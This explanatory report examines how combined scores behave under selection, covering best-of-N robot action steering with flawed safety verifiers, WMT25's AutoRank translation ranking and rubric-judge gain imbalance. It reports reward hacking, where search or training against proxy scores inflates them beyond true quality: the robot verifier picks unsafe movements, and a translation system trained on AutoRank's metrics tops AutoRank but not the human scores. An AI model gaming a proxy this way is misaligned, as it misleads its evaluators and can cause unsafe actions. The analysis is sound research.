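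How much work the trusted labels take depends on the task. For mathematics, an answer key to the 200 calibration questions was enough, since a program could grade every candidate against it. Without a key, someone would have to grade up to 200 candidates per question, or 40,000 in total. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino leave qualities that have no answer key, such as safety, for future work, though researchers have tried both soft selection and fitted weights on robots, as the next section describes.

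## Robot actions chosen by a safety score plus a task score

A robot told to put an apple on a plate without touching a nearby person's hand has two goals that can conflict, because the quickest path to the plate may run through the hand. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored candidate movements for safety and for progress, added the two scores, and measured how the results changed as the number of candidates grew. Their work is a preprint and covers only simulated robots. The scores came from a physics simulator, so the researchers could add known errors to it and compare the results with those from an error-free copy.

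### How the robot chooses

The candidates come from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Khattar and colleagues used one called π0.5 without retraining it. At each decision, the model generates N short sequences of commands, with N between 1 and 75. A scoring program, the verifier, simulates five control steps of each sequence and picks the one with the highest combined score. The robot carries out five steps, and the process repeats. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, or 40 choices.

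The combined score is

R = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × T.

The safety score S is −v/5, with a minimum of −1, where v is the number of constraint violations the verifier predicts. One violation therefore gives −0.2, although the paper's text gives −1 for each violation, which doesn't match its formula. The task score T ranges from −1 to 1 and is the sum of points for progress, divided by 5. For instance, once the gripper holds the object, moving it 10 centimetres closer to its target earns 2 points, and meeting a goal condition earns 3. A movement that finishes the task can reach T = 1, so with four predicted violations it still scores 0.1 overall, more than the 0 for safely standing still.

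The tasks come from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to check safety constraints at every time step. Khattar and colleagues used its four physical suites: grasping objects by a safe part, interacting with people, avoiding obstacles on a table, and avoiding hands that hold objects. Each suite has five tasks at each of three levels (L0 to L2), for 60 cases in total. They ran every case ten times for each verifier and each N.

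One of the three injected errors added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to each predicted object coordinate. Another made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third made it respond too strongly. The errors affected only the scoring, and the robot then acted in the unaltered simulator. A "perfect verifier" also used the unaltered simulator for scoring.

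### Results over all 60 cases

Safe completion means the robot finished the task without any violation in the episode. The last column gives the percentage of episodes with at least one violation.

| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Position noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
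| The three flawed verifiers together | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection with a flawed verifier still helped a little on average. It achieved about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. Adding more candidates also had limited benefit for task completion, since the perfect verifier had already reached about 50 per cent safe completion by N = 5.

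Position noise did the most damage, probably because a 10-centimetre error is as large as the movement that earns full marks for carrying an object toward its target. The highest of 75 scores therefore often belongs to the candidate whose score the noise inflated most. The chosen actions had an average predicted score of 0.190, but only 0.020 when the unaltered simulator scored them. With the two faulty arms the gap was much smaller, about 0.006 and 0.005, even though violations remained far above the perfect verifier's 4.5 per cent, because violations are rare and barely affect an average score. Safe completion over the whole episode is a better reference measure than the unaltered simulator's score, which covers only five steps and lets progress make up for violations.

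### Cases where more candidates did harm

For some tasks, results got worse as N increased. The first, second and last rows below each cover five tasks, with 50 episodes per percentage. The other two rows each cover one task, with ten episodes per percentage.

| Tasks and error | N | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with people, L2, arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
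| Avoiding obstacles, L0, arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can, position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Avoiding obstacles, L0, position noise | 30 → 75 | 32% → 20% | 14% → 18% |

Khattar and colleagues picked such examples after seeing the results, to show the effect. The fall from 82 to 70 per cent is a difference of six episodes in 50, and a drop at least that large would occur roughly one time in ten even if the true rate had stayed the same. With twelve groups of tasks and three errors, a few such drops would occur by chance. When they increased the repetitions from ten to 18, safe completion in that group still fell, from 77 to 64 per cent, while it stayed above 80 per cent with the perfect verifier. The pattern for avoiding obstacles with the over-strong arm weakened.

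The drops in both groups with the over-strong arm were not reward hacking, because the predicted score fell too. The robot did worse, but the verifier did not rate its actions more highly. The last row fits the definition better, since the average predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202 while the score from the unaltered simulator fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. The gap also widened when the robot had to place a frying pan with position noise. Between N = 5 and N = 75, the predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196 and the unaltered simulator's score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. But with the flawed verifier the robot almost never completed that task at any N, so its success rate had little room to fall. With the perfect verifier, its success rate reached 100 per cent.

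Scores learned from preferences provide stronger evidence that search can worsen robots' performance. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) had simulated robots plan their movements with such scores. Relying on the scores more heavily cut the true return by up to 76 per cent, even though the scores agreed with 75 to 97 per cent of the held-out preference labels. In a separate test of best-of-N, with a scorer trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, the chosen action was worse than a single noisy action from N = 16 onward. They prove that planning with a score is guaranteed to produce a gain only if the score correlates positively with true return among the movements the planner is choosing between. This is the covariance condition from the normal model, applied to one decision at a time. Accuracy on held-out labels does not show that the condition holds, because the planner's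 proposals may differ from the labeled movements.

### Two routes to an unsafe action

Khattar and colleagues distinguish accepted unsafe choices, where the verifier predicts a violation but the task score outweighs it, from missed unsafe choices, where the verifier predicts no violation but one occurs. In an invented example, the gripper already holds the apple. The direct path moves the apple 10 centimetres closer to the plate but brushes an obstacle once. A detour avoids the obstacle but moves the apple only 4 centimetres closer.

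| Movement | Safety S | Task T | Combined R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Direct path, contact predicted | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Direct path, contact missed | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Even if the verifier predicts the contact, the direct path still scores higher, 0.10 to 0.08. The combined score would therefore select an unsafe path even with a perfect verifier, because of how it weights safety and progress. Giving safety more than 1.2 times the weight of progress would reverse the choice.

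Now suppose the simulated arm responds too strongly and swings clear of an obstacle that the real arm will touch. The direct path then wins, 0.20 to 0.08. Increasing the safety weight doesn't help, because both movements have a safety score of zero and differ only in progress.

The verifier is more likely to make this mistake when there are more proposals. If one proposal in 50 is a fast movement with an unpredicted contact, a set of five proposals will include at least one such movement about 10 per cent of the time, and a set of 75 will include one 78 per cent of the time. Such a movement is likely to be selected because it has no predicted violation and makes good progress.

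### What a safety filter removes

Safety-first selection is a case of threshold followed by ranking. It picks the candidate with the highest task score among those with no predicted violation. In the example, it chooses the detour if the verifier predicts the contact and the direct path otherwise. It therefore eliminates accepted unsafe choices but leaves the missed ones. Whenever the weighted sum picks a candidate with no predicted violation, safety-first selection picks the same one, because all such candidates have S = 0 and the weighted sum ranks them by task score alone.

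Khattar and colleagues measured this under position noise, using saved decisions from the 40 cases at levels L0 and L1. They applied safety-first selection to the first N of the 75 candidates at each decision. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75, out of at most 16,000 decisions.

Some of that increase may come from a change in which decisions were counted. The count leaves out decisions in which no candidate looked safe. There were 268 of these at N = 5 and none at N = 75, so the later count included decisions that were probably among the hardest. The tests with the two faulty arms avoid this problem, because there the researchers counted missed choices made by the weighted sum, which always selects something. As N grew, missed choices rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. Khattar and colleagues did not let a robot act on safety-first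 selection throughout an episode, so its effect on safe completion is unknown.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proves that if a fixed filter screens a robot's actions, a learned score can only reorder the actions that the filter admits, however bad the score is. The proof does not cover hazards missing from the filter's model of the robot. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot behavior, similarly concludes that predefined rules are credible only where the estimates of the robot's surroundings and the assumptions about its motion are accurate.

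Even when a check correctly finds the next movement safe, the robot may be unable to finish its task safely afterwards. A five-step forecast cannot rule out these "safe dead ends", which *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes as movements that break no constraint themselves but leave the robot's policy with no safe way to finish.

A filter's results also depend on the plans the model proposes. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) had a model write 12 plans for each of 15 simulated scenes. In two scenes none of the 12 was safe, so no selection rule could exceed 87 per cent safety. Ramesh and Huang removed malformed or physically impossible plans before scoring the rest. Equal weights then did as well as weights chosen separately for each task, because the remaining plans had such similar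 scores that changing the weights rarely changed which plan was selected.

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) tested a strict priority order on a simulated delivery robot, which had to avoid impassable ground first and lawns second. The rule takes 16 proposed paths, keeps those close to the lowest terrain risk, and then keeps the ones among these that cross nearly the least lawn. Selection alone raised successful deliveries from 44.3 to 48.0 out of 60 and cut the distance driven on grass from 9.2 to 7.0 metres per trip. Changing the paths themselves under the same priority order raised successes to 56.0 and cut the distance on grass to 2.6 metres. Weighted sums that also changed the paths reached at most 51.0 successes and cut the distance on grass to 6.3 metres at best. A long trip can accumulate a far larger lawn penalty than a short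 one, so a weight that puts terrain first on one trip may not do so on another. On tabletop tasks, where the penalties varied less, a tuned weighted sum did as well as the priority order.

### Softer selection and refitted weights

Khattar and colleagues then tried two remedies taken from work on language models, keeping N at 75. The first was soft best-of-N, which picks high-scoring candidates more often without always taking the top one. With the best settings, safe completion rose from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent for the weak arm and from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent for the strong one, while violations fell to 5.2 and 7.2 per cent respectively. Under position noise the change was small: safe completion rose from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent and violations fell from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. No single setting was best in every case. They chose the best of four settings using the same episodes that produced these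 figures, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

The second remedy adapted SLOP, the weight-fitting method of Wang and colleagues. For each error, it fitted one pair of weights on saved decisions to maximize the unaltered simulator's score for the selected candidates. The table compares the results of soft selection under equal weights and under the fitted weights.

| Error | Fitted weights (safety, task) | Safe completion | Violations |
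|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 0, 8.43 | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 6.80, 5.35 | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 5.79, 12.08 | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

Fitting the weights helped most in the group where safe completion had fallen from 82 to 70 per cent. At N = 75, 43 of 50 episodes ended in safe completion with fitted weights, compared with 34 with equal weights, and the number of episodes with violations fell from six to two. Over all the test cases with the strong arm, the improvement was slight.

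With the weak arm, refitting made both measures worse, even though it gave safety relatively more weight. The cause may be added randomness rather than the new balance between the scores. Refitting cut the multiplier from about 326 for both scores to 109 for safety and 86 for progress, and smaller multipliers make soft selection more random. The fit also used only 90 decisions from three tasks, which the researchers then left out of the test.

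Under position noise, the weights were fitted and tested on the same 60 cases, which should have favored them. The fitted safety weight was zero, so predicted violations no longer affected the combined score, and both safe completion and violations rose. This can happen because the fitting target weights safety and progress equally, so enough extra progress can offset a violation.

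## Translation systems ranked by an average of five metrics

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year, so each candidate here is a system rather than a single output. In 2025, 36 teams took part in its main task. The organizers added language models and online translation services, for a total of 60 systems, and could not have people judge them all. They used a combined score, AutoRank, to decide which systems human annotators would see. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the method and every component score, so readers can recompute the ranking with other weights.

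### Five metrics on one scale

Two of the five components are language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which grade translations from 0 to 100 using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. They use the source text but no human reference translation. XCOMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and they compare a translation with a human reference. CometKiwi is trained the same way but needs no reference. The organizers mixed the types because reference-based metrics usually agree better with human ratings when the reference is good, while a bad reference does not affect the others.

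For each language pair, the organizers average each metric over all the paragraphs a system translated. They then put the five averages on a common scale by "median-interpercentile scaling". If x is a system's average on one metric, its scaled score is

z = (x − median) / (highest score − 25th percentile),

where the median, the highest score and the percentile are taken over all systems for that language pair. The five scaled scores count equally in the system's overall average. The last step converts that average into AutoRank:

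AutoRank = 1 + (N − 1) × (best average − system's average) / (best average − worst average).

AutoRank runs from 1 for the best system to N for the worst, where N is the number of systems. A system's AutoRank can differ from its place in the ranking. For example, the system in eighth place can have an AutoRank of 5.6.

*Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous year's version, which used only MetricX and CometKiwi. It rescaled each metric linearly between the worst and best system, then averaged the two, so one very bad system could compress the others' scores into a narrow range. For Czech–Ukrainian, 17 of the 20 listed systems ended up between 1.0 and 3.0, while the worst was at 21.0. The newer version measures spread from the 25th percentile upward, so a few very bad systems no longer determine how much a metric's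 differences count. The final conversion still uses the worst system as an endpoint, but the order is already fixed by then.

The new scaling also limits what a team can gain by inflating one metric. Because the median is never below the 25th percentile, z never exceeds 1, so one metric can add at most 0.2 to a system's average. A very low score on one metric can lower the average by much more than 0.2, since z has no such limit in that direction.

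For language pairs without a human reference, the organizers dropped CometKiwi, since XCOMET and MetricX can also run without references and would have duplicated it. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, AutoRank used only chrF++, which counts overlapping strings of characters and words, because nobody had established that the neural metrics work for those languages.

### Which systems people got to judge

The usual target was 18 systems per language pair. The first eight places went to the constrained systems with the best AutoRank. A constrained system has at most 20 billion parameters, uses publicly available models and data, and releases its weights. The remaining places went to the best of the other systems, constrained or not. For any system that was not selected, AutoRank became the official result.

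The reserved places changed which systems received human evaluation for English–Egyptian Arabic. AyaExpanse-32B and ONLINE-W missed out with AutoRanks of 8.4 and 9.0, while IRB-MT was included with 10.8, which placed it 22nd of 37. The annotators then ranked IRB-MT sixth among the machine systems. AutoRank may have underrated some of the systems it excluded just as much, but this can't be checked without human scores.

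### Egyptian Arabic with other weights

AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT ("Shy"), a 7-billion-parameter system from Tencent, first for Egyptian Arabic with 1.0. Gemini-2.5-Pro came eighth with 5.6, although both judges scored it higher than Shy. The scaled scores below are recomputed from the published averages. MetricX predicts errors, so its scores are negative and higher is better.

| Metric | Shy | Gemini | Median | Spread | Shy, scaled | Gemini, scaled |
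|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 67.7 | 21.3 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 64.1 | 28.4 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 | −8.5 | 4.2 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.247 | 0.168 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.132 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Mistral-7B had the worst average, −1.68, which is 2.299 below Shy's. Gemini's average is 0.298 below Shy's, so its AutoRank is 1 + 36 × 0.298/2.299, or about 5.7, which matches the published 5.6 apart from rounding. The three trained metrics give Shy a lead of 0.40 over Gemini in the average, and the two judges' scores reduce that lead by only 0.10.

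With equal weights, the judges account for 40 per cent of the total weight. The next table varies that share and divides the rest equally among the trained metrics, except in the second row, where each of the three metric types gets a third.

| Weight on the judges | Shy's place | Gemini's place |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 15 |
| 33% (a third for each type) | 1 | 9 |
| 40% (AutoRank) | 1 | 8 |
| 50% | 1 | 7 |
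| 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 100% | 8 | 1 |

Gemini takes first place from Shy once the judges have about 73 per cent of the weight, so Shy stays first under any moderate change in the weights. Shy also ranks first if the average is replaced by the minimum or the median of the five scaled scores.

Human annotators strongly disagreed with AutoRank's ranking. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports their scores. The annotators marked each error as minor or major, then scored the paragraph from 0 to 100. AutoRank's top four systems got between 1.4 and 3.7, including Shy at 3.2, while GPT-4.1 got 77.0, Command A 74.0 and Gemini 60.6.

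The component scores show where AutoRank went wrong. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the human scores across the 18 machine systems that people judged. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Score | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 judge | 0.74 |
| Command A judge | 0.39 |
| MetricX | −0.43 |
| XCOMET | −0.56 |
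| CometKiwi | −0.83 |
| AutoRank | −0.27 |

The average of the five metrics ranked the systems much less accurately than the GPT-4.1 judge alone would have. The judges were also competing as translators, but they don't appear to have favoured their own work. The GPT-4.1 judge put Gemini first, the Command A judge put Command A eighth, and people rated both judges' translations more favourably than the judges did.

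A likely cause is the variety of Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, an error that metrics are likely to miss unless they are given the target language. The prompt for the two judges named it, but all three trained metrics could give high scores to fluent text in the wrong variety, and averaging cannot remove an error that most of the components share.

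A veto on text in the wrong variety would address this, if a reliable check existed. The organizers ran a language identifier on the translations, though not as part of AutoRank. It often misidentified Serbian in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian but identified the same text correctly in Cyrillic, so a veto based on it would have rejected good translations.

### The other fifteen language pairs

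Egyptian Arabic was the worst case. The table below compares AutoRank with human scores for all 16 pairs. It includes only the machine systems that people judged, 18 to 20 per pair. Places follow the average scores, and tied systems share the better place.

| Language pair | Shy: AutoRank → human | Gemini: AutoRank → human | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 1 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 0.95 |
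| English–Serbian | 1 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 0.88 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 1 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 0.88 |
| English–Korean | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 0.87 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 17 → 18 | 1 → 1 | 0.83 |
| English–Ukrainian | 1 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 0.83 |
| English–Italian | 1 → 4 | 3 → 1 | 0.83 |
| English–Czech | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 0.80 |
| Czech–German | 1 → 5 | 4 → 1 | 0.79 |
| English–Estonian | 1 → 5 | 2 → 1 | 0.77 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1 → 4 | 3 → 1 | 0.77 |
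| English–Russian | 1 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 0.69 |
| English–Chinese | 1 → 2 | 2 → 9 | 0.68 |
| English–Japanese | 1 → 7 | 3 → 1 | 0.63 |
| English–Maasai | 1 → 5 | 8 → 1 | 0.27 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 → 12 | 8 → 3 | −0.27 |

AutoRank was a reasonable guide to the human scores for most language pairs, with a median correlation of about 0.8, but it was much less reliable at identifying the best system. Shy ranked first in 15 pairs by AutoRank but in only one by human scores, where its lead over Gemini was not statistically significant. Still, the human scores placed Shy in the top four in ten pairs and first among constrained systems in ten. For English–Italian, it trailed Gemini by only 0.7 points, and that difference was not significant either.

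The human scores are a better reference, but not a perfect one. On paragraphs that every annotator scored, the annotators' scores correlated at 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only at 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. The best Maasai system averaged only 9.8 out of 100. Some annotators for Serbian marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in Latin script, but gave such paragraphs scores anywhere from 10 to 90.

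### Systems trained on the metrics

The organizers had warned about bias before the human results were in. Some teams had optimized their systems for the metrics in AutoRank, and some had used GEMBA-ESA, the judges' prompt, directly as a reward. Kocmi and colleagues hoped that mixing several kinds of metric would reduce the problem, but they conceded that the trained metrics correlate strongly with one another and that teams could optimize for judges too. Citing Kovacs and colleagues (2024), they note that such optimization can inflate scores beyond a system's real ability.

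Teams used metrics as training rewards and to choose among several candidate translations of a text. Nine teams reported choosing with a reference-free quality estimation metric such as CometKiwi. Eleven used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to all the others according to a metric.

*Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training the Shy system in two phases. The developers first had several strong language models translate the same texts and fine-tuned their own model on the results. They then applied GRPO with a "composite reward function" that scores each translation from several perspectives, aiming to match both human preferences and evaluation metrics. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the reward signals were XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA with the language model DeepSeek V3. AutoRank used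 the smaller XCOMET-XL, and GEMBA with two other models, so Shy was trained on close variants of three of AutoRank's five metrics.

Kocmi and colleagues say only that metric optimization may explain the gap between Shy's AutoRank and its human scores. Their caution is justified. For Maasai, AutoRank consisted of chrF++ alone, which is not among Shy's reported rewards, yet Shy still dropped from first place in AutoRank to fifth in the human ranking. In Egyptian Arabic, annotators gave AyaExpanse-8B and CommandR7B scores of 2.0 and 3.7. The organizers had collected those translations by prompting general-purpose models, without using a metric to choose among outputs, so metric optimization isn't needed to explain the low scores. Systems that use metrics can also translate well. Algharb used both minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation, and people ranked it first for English–Chinese.

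Laniqo, which also used both methods, is a more suggestive case. In English–Czech it beat Gemini on XCOMET, 0.608 to 0.574, and on CometKiwi, 0.643 to 0.633. The judges gave it 67.3 and 69.9, against 83.8 and 91.5 for Gemini. People agreed with the judges, scoring Laniqo 66.1 and Gemini 88.7. Combining the metrics helped here, because the judges' low scores pulled Laniqo down to an AutoRank of 8.6, behind eleven other systems. Showing that selection by metric caused the mismatch would require comparing Laniqo's translations with and without that step.

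The organizers tested one trick, copying the source text instead of translating it. Human translations averaged 0.55 on CometKiwi, and untranslated source text averaged 0.23. When the first half of each paragraph was source text and the second half was a human translation, the score was 0.38, slightly below the 0.41 for the second half alone, so adding copied text did not raise the CometKiwi score.

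### Choosing among translations of one text

Ranking systems is easier than choosing the best translation of a single paragraph, because averaging scores over a test set removes much of the random error. The WMT25 metrics often disagreed about single paragraphs. Kocmi and colleagues used each metric to sort the systems' translations of each paragraph into ten groups, from worst to best. For 24 per cent of about 370,000 translations, the highest and lowest placements were at least six groups apart.

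*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well metrics pick the best of eight translations. The team used about 200 English texts for each of two target languages and sampled eight of the WMT25 translations of each text. They then checked how often a metric's first choice was also the annotators'. Random choice would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time.

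| Scorer | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 15.7% | 16.0% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, comparing pairs | 20.2% | 36.0% |

The first two are AutoRank metrics, and they did little better than chance. The Gemini judge compared every pair of translations twice, once in each order, instead of assigning scores, and the translation with the best record won. Swapping the order matters because judges can favour a position. On the Chinese texts, the older Gemini-2.5-Flash gave inconsistent verdicts for 51 per cent of pairs when the order changed, and Gemini-3.5-Flash did so for 14 per cent.

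The weak result for Chinese may be partly due to the human scores, since those annotators agreed so little. The candidates also came from different systems, some already optimized for such metrics, so the test may be harder than choosing among one model's translations. Wu and colleagues tested each metric separately, so their results don't show whether a combination would have chosen better.

### What changed in 2026

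For the 2026 conference, the organizers stopped using AutoRank to select systems for human evaluation. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate all systems, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". However, WMT (2026) planned to exclude obviously broken systems and, if there were far too many entries, the worst unconstrained ones. It also dropped the preliminary automatic ranking.

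The resulting findings paper, *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, is named after the two changes that were meant to make this affordable. "Contrastive" means that annotators judge several translations of a text at once, the format that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) proposes. "Dynamic" means that WMT planned to show annotators the weaker systems less and less often as the evaluation went on, so that early human judgments, instead of metrics, would determine where most of the annotators' time went.

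WMT26 also tested the metrics against the new human scores. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a Tencent report that shares three authors with the Shy paper, quotes the results for eight language pairs, averaging agreement on single segments and on whole systems. A Gemini-3.6-Flash judge reached 0.830 and an entry that combined several scorers reached 0.826, so combining brought no advantage over the best single judge. XCOMET-XXL reached 0.681 and an older CometKiwi 0.575, both below the 0.746 of chrF, a simple measure of character overlap. The references may have helped chrF, because according to WMT they were machine translations that people had edited or a program had selected. Using a language model did not guarantee a high score, since a judge based on the older Llama 3.3 70B reached only 0.697.

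## Equal weights with unequal influence

AutoRank puts its five metrics on a common scale before averaging them. Without that step, the component whose scores vary most has the most influence on the ranking, whatever the stated weights. Suppose the shop rates four replies from 0 to 10 for accuracy and friendliness and weights the two equally. For the last column, the shop first standardizes each component by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

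| Reply | Accuracy | Friendliness | Average | Sum of standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 6 | 6.8 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 4 | 5.6 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 2 | 4.3 | −2.73 |

The average puts the replies in the same order as friendliness alone, because friendliness scores have about six times the spread of accuracy scores. Reply 1, the most accurate, would win only if accuracy had more than 77 per cent of the weight. With standardized scores, Reply 1 wins at equal weights.

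Whether that is a better choice depends on why the accuracy scores are so close together. If the scoring program rarely gives scores outside 6 to 8, a gap of 0.6 may reflect a serious mistake about the returns policy. If the replies are about equally accurate, the gap may be noise, and standardizing lets that noise determine which reply is selected.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a component's influence by its correlation with the total:

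correlation = (σᵢ² + covariances with the other components) / (σᵢ × σ),

where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation and σ is the total's. For uncorrelated components this reduces to σᵢ/σ. In their simulated example, two equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, which gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98.

### Why equalizing the criteria backfired

In rubric judging, some of this difference comes from the judge. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* examines judges that score each criterion by the log-probability of answering "Yes" minus that of answering "No". The gain of criterion k, written Δₖ, is the judge's mean score when an answer meets the criterion minus its mean score when the answer does not. Any score then splits into three parts:

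score = aₖ + Δₖ × Yₖ + εₖ,

where aₖ is the mean score for answers that fail the criterion, Yₖ is 1 if this answer meets it and 0 if not, and εₖ is the residual, the part that the two means don't explain. With K equally weighted criteria, meeting criterion k adds Δₖ/K to the combined score on average. On PointRubric, a dataset that records which criteria each answer meets, the gains of a Mistral-7B judge averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the average gain therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as one the same distance below.

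To compare answers i and j, subtract their combined scores. The aₖ cancel. Writing each gain as the average gain Δ̄ plus its deviation from that average gives

Sᵢ − Sⱼ = B + G + E

B = Δ̄ × (nᵢ − nⱼ) / K

G = sum of (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ) / K

E = sum of (εᵢₖ − εⱼₖ) / K,

where n is the number of criteria an answer meets. B, the base signal, favours the answer that meets more criteria. G, the gain imbalance, favours the answer that meets the high-gain ones. E contains the residuals. In this invented example, the first answer meets two criteria out of three and the second meets one.

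| Answer | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 2 and 3 | −10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Meets only 1 | 32 | −10 | −10 | 4 | −4 |

The gains are 42, 18 and 18, and average 26. B is 26/3, or 8.67, in favour of the first answer, but G is −10.67, so the worse answer wins by 2 points. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's raw scores ranked 99.00 per cent of pairs correctly when G favoured the better answer, but 86.44 per cent when it favoured the worse one.

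An obvious remedy is to give every criterion the same gain by subtracting aₖ from each score and dividing by Δₖ. The researchers did this using the true labels, which a working system would not have. The table gives the percentage of groups in which every pair of answers was in the right order. The second dataset, RubricHub-6, has six answers and 16 criteria per prompt. Its labels come from a model's review, not from people.

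| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Equal gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Equalizing the gains made every ranking worse. It sets G to zero but also divides the residuals by the gains. A residual of 3 points shrinks to 0.07 on a criterion with a gain of 42. On one with a gain of 2, it becomes 1.5, more than the credit for meeting a criterion. A small gain often means that the judge can hardly tell whether an answer meets the criterion, so that criterion should have less influence, as it does in the raw scores. The drop may also have been larger because the researchers estimated each gain from a single group of answers, and some estimates were probably close to zero by chance.

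### Limiting extreme scores

The paper's own remedy, which needs no labels, limits how far any one criterion can move the result. For each prompt, it pools all the scores for all the answers and divides them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves scores closest to their cluster's median. It then raises any score below the low cluster's median to that median, lowers any score above the high cluster's median to that median, and averages as before. In the example, the medians are −10 and 8, so the 32 becomes 8 and the better answer wins by 6 points.

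Clipping gave the best results in the table, though on PointRubric with the Qwen judge its advantage over raw scores was only two groups out of 417. Clipping only the high scores ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both ends. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing one very high score from outweighing several ordinary ones. Clipping high scores also limits how much a candidate can gain by inflating one score, but not how much it can gain by inflating several.

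The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks, using the combined score as the GRPO reward. Its WritingBench score, averaged over three runs, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores and to 52.2 with clipped scores. Another automated judge assigned the WritingBench scores.

Stated weights were a poor way to express importance. PointRubric gives hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. Using those weights instead of equal ones lowered the share of fully correct rankings in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two, even though the reference ranking used the same 3-to-1 weights. A criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times its gain, so a hard criterion with a third of a soft criterion's gain has the same effective weight as the soft one.

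### Summing and normalizing in training

Ichihara and colleagues trained language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the total, and the readability scores varied more. With Llama-3.2-3B, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One output scored 0.99 for readability although it was simple English with no Japanese characters. GPT-4o-mini, the reference measure, rated the trained model's translations above the original model's 35.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers normalized each reward before adding them, that figure rose to 68.8 per cent.

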